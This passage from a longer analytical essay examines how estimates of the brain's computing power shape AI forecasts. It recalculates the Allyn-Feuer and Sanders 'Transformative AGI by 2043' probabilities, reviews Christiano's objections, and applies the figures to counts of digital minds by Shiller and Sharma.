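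Starting small is the robust choice only if a warning comes in time. If AI arrived too suddenly for the small start to help, starting small would cost 115 in that future, more than waiting would, and minimax regret would favour waiting. A government that starts small therefore needs to decide in advance what would make it expand the effort. One good trigger would be a simple spiking model of a fly or mouse that learns new things and remembers them as long as the animal does, because it would make the low estimates much more likely.

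Lempert, Popper and Bankes also expect robust strategies to change as new information comes in. In their worked example, on sustainable development, they found that no fixed near-term strategy was robust, and then compared strategies that set milestones or respond to events.

*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes a method that tests plans against hundreds to millions of computer-generated scenarios, as an alternative to using models to describe a single best-estimate future. Sandberg's 100,000 scenarios could be used this way. An analyst would look for the scenarios in which a proposed plan does badly and work out what they have in common, instead of counting how many end before 2064. The analyst would still have to judge whether the scenarios cover a wide enough range.

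### A forecast built on 10^20

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) rely on a high estimate of the brain's computing power in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, an essay for an Open Philanthropy contest. They define transformative AGI, roughly, as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. To estimate the chance that it arrives by 2043, they multiply the probabilities of ten necessary steps, each conditional on the earlier ones, and get 0.4%. The least likely step, at 16%, is that running the AI will cost less than $25 an hour per human equivalent.

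One estimate is that the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s. It starts from about 10^15 FLOP/s and adds three orders of magnitude because real neurons are more complicated than artificial ones, citing Beniaguev and colleagues. It adds two more on the grounds that a neuron processes its inputs whether or not it fires, and that it could fire about 100 times a second but on average fires only about once.

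They describe Carlsmith's range as 10^15 to 10^21 FLOP/s and put their own figure near the top. Carlsmith's preferred range was 10^13 to 10^17, so the minimum they give is actually his central figure. Their addition for complicated neurons is also much harder to defend now that Spieler and colleagues have imitated the same model neuron with about a thousandth of the parameters, which implies 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP/s for a whole brain. That estimate already includes a thousand updates a second for every neuron, so it needs no further correction for neurons that are not firing.

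The cost depends heavily on which estimate is used. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assume that an H100 performs 10^15 useful operations a second and costs $2.50 an hour to rent in bulk. Under their estimate of the computing power a brain requires, emulating one would have cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour in 2023, and reaching their limit of $25 an hour would take an improvement of about five orders of magnitude. If a brain requires only 10^15 FLOP/s, the cost in 2023 was $2.50 an hour.

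Faster progress in chips would not by itself close a 100,000-fold gap in 15 years. Performance per dollar was expected to improve about 38-fold in that time if recent trends continued. Even at the 49% a year that Epoch AI has measured since 2023, it would improve about 400-fold.

They do allow for AI that needs much less computing than a brain. They divide the possible requirements into ten groups, from 10^16 FLOP/s or less to 10^25 or more, and give each a 10% chance. They then combine these chances with their probabilities for cheaper computing. Nearly 15 of the resulting 16 percentage points come from the two lowest groups, so the result depends heavily on where the range starts.

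Moving all ten groups down by five orders of magnitude, to centre them near Carlsmith's figure, raises the probability of the cost step from 16% to about 66% and the overall probability from 0.4% to 1.6%. Another step, that industry can build enough chips and power plants, has a probability of 46% and also depends on how much computing an AGI needs. If that step were certain, the overall probability would rise further, to 3.6%.

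These figures, recalculated from the essay's tables, contradict its title but not its broader claim that transformative AGI by 2043 is unlikely. Even if both steps were certain, the other eight would keep the probability at 5.4%. But the difference between 0.4% and 1.6% matters to a government that considers being ready too late 99 times as bad as being ready too early. It should be ready by the date when the chance of AGI having arrived reaches 1%, which is after 2043 under the lower estimate and before 2043 under the higher one.

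### The replies

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objected at length when the essay appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum as *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*. He was most sceptical of the cost step. He read the brain figure as implying up to 10 million operations each time a synapse passes on a spike. If so, reproducing the visual cortex would take millions of times more computing than anyone had ever used, yet programs already matched people on a range of visual tasks.

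He also did not accept that the hundreds of proteins in a synapse are evidence of a huge amount of computation, since they have many other functions. And he found it implausible that neurons would compute so much internally while communicating so little of it to each other.

Christiano later added that part of his criticism was unfair, because the essay does consider AI that is far more efficient than a brain. He still thought the essay's 20% chance of a thousandfold reduction in computing was too low. That 20% has to cover two possibilities: that the brain does much less useful computing than the essay assumes, and that programmers find much better algorithms.

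Sanders replied that he and Allyn-Feuer do not think an AGI would have to simulate neurons precisely, and that they expect AI to surpass brains at more and more tasks. Christiano then asked where their figure came from, since they had treated the computing needed to imitate a neuron accurately as a measure of the useful computing the neuron does. This is his strongest objection, because the essay is about the cost of doing human work. That cost depends on task-matching compute, and copying each neuron accurately may take far more.

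Some of Christiano's other arguments were weaker. He had inferred from the essay that a program running at 10^14 FLOP/s would be unlikely to drive as well as a person. He conceded that this inference was probably unjustified, because the essay did not say how much of the brain people use when driving.

He also calculated that if each operation erased 16 bits, 10^20 operations a second would use at least 5 watts, a large share of the brain's power. At 10^21, the upper end of their estimate, the same calculation gives about 50 watts, more than twice what the brain uses. Sanders answered that a multiplication does not have to erase 16 bits, because a device can keep one of the inputs alongside the result. The energy argument therefore casts doubt on the upper figure only if the brain's operations are irreversible.

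### How many digital minds?

Estimates of the computing power needed to emulate a brain can also change estimates of how many minds a given amount of hardware could run. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, a report for the research group Rethink Priorities, counts AI systems with traits such as stable goals, a consistent personality and the ability to learn. These traits make a system a candidate for moral concern, whether or not it is conscious.

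One of Shiller's two methods estimates the number of digital minds by multiplying the computing power of all the world's AI chips by the fraction that runs digital minds, then dividing by the FLOP/s each mind needs. For a human brain, Shiller adopts Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s. The main results use a much lower figure, 1.4 × 10^12, based on Llama-2 7B, a small language model from 2023, because future AI will probably not resemble a brain.

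The table compares these figures with two of the Roadmap's printed totals. The third column assumes 10^21 FLOP/s of hardware. The last column uses Shiller's moderate scenario for 2050, in which digital minds run on 0.01% of the world's AI computing power, or 3.25 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

| What each mind needs | FLOP/s per mind | Minds on 10^21 FLOP/s | Minds in 2050, moderate scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
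| Small language model | 1.4 × 10^12 | About 710 million | About 2.3 billion |
| Human brain, Carlsmith's figure | 10^15 | 1 million | About 3.3 million |
| Spiking model | 10^18 | 1,000 | About 3,300 |
| Compartment model | 10^22 | None in real time | None in real time |

At 10^22 FLOP/s, the hardware in the third column could run one mind at a tenth of normal speed.

Shiller concludes that computing power is unlikely to be a hard limit on the number of digital minds, and that demand will matter more. This is true for the small language model and probably for Carlsmith's figure, but not for the compartment model, because all the world's AI chips in the same scenario could run only about 3,300 such minds.

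The right row depends on what one wants to count. The 10^22 figure is irrelevant to a chatbot that acts as a friend or an assistant, because nothing in the program corresponds to a neuron. The compartment model may be close to the truth for scanned copies of particular people, where the language-model figure is irrelevant.

Neither a high nor a low estimate is obviously the cautious choice. If the estimate of computing power per mind is too high, society may overlook millions of beings whose welfare matters, and if it is too low, people may worry about the welfare of a vast population that doesn't exist. Shiller mentions the risks of attributing moral status to too few systems and to too many, without saying which is more pressing.

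Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, measures the world's computing power in "brain-equivalents". Sharma estimates that 1.8 to 11 × 10^21 FLOP/s of machine-learning computing was available in 2024. At the 10^16 FLOP/s Sharma adopts for one brain, that equals 180,000 to 1.1 million brain-equivalents. A range of 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP/s per brain widens this to between 18,000 and 11 million. At 10^22 FLOP/s per brain, the same computing power would equal about one brain at most.

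Sharma cites Sandberg and Bostrom as one source for the range of 10^15 to 10^17, although their figures run from 10^15 to 10^43. The narrower range is reasonable for a rough measure of useful computing, and Sharma warns against reading the result as a number of minds. But a reader who takes "brain-equivalent" to mean an emulated person could be wrong by many more orders of magnitude than the stated uncertainty.

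### What a high default is good for

A high default estimate is useful in an argument with sceptics. People who hope to see brain emulation in their lifetimes have an obvious motive to pick a low figure. If they can show that the hardware for human-level AI will be ready soon even if it needs 10^22 FLOP/s, they are hard to accuse of wishful thinking.

An estimate is better protected from objections if it uses a figure that counts against its own conclusion, so a low figure is safer for someone arguing for a late date. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders could have used 10^15 and reported a probability of 2% to 4%. That would have been less striking than 0.4%, but Christiano's objections to their brain figure would have had little force against it.

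Readers can also see a single high figure, ask why the forecaster chose it, and replace it with their own. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders published their calculations and invited readers to substitute other probabilities, so readers can test how much the result depends on the estimate for the brain. This would be harder with a distribution whose weights come from private judgment.

A planner can use a high estimate as one end of a range, to check whether a proposed law or research programme would still make sense if the hardware arrived late. A forecaster who can give only one number should say which mistake it is meant to avoid, for instance by labelling 10^22 FLOP/s as a figure for sizing a machine.
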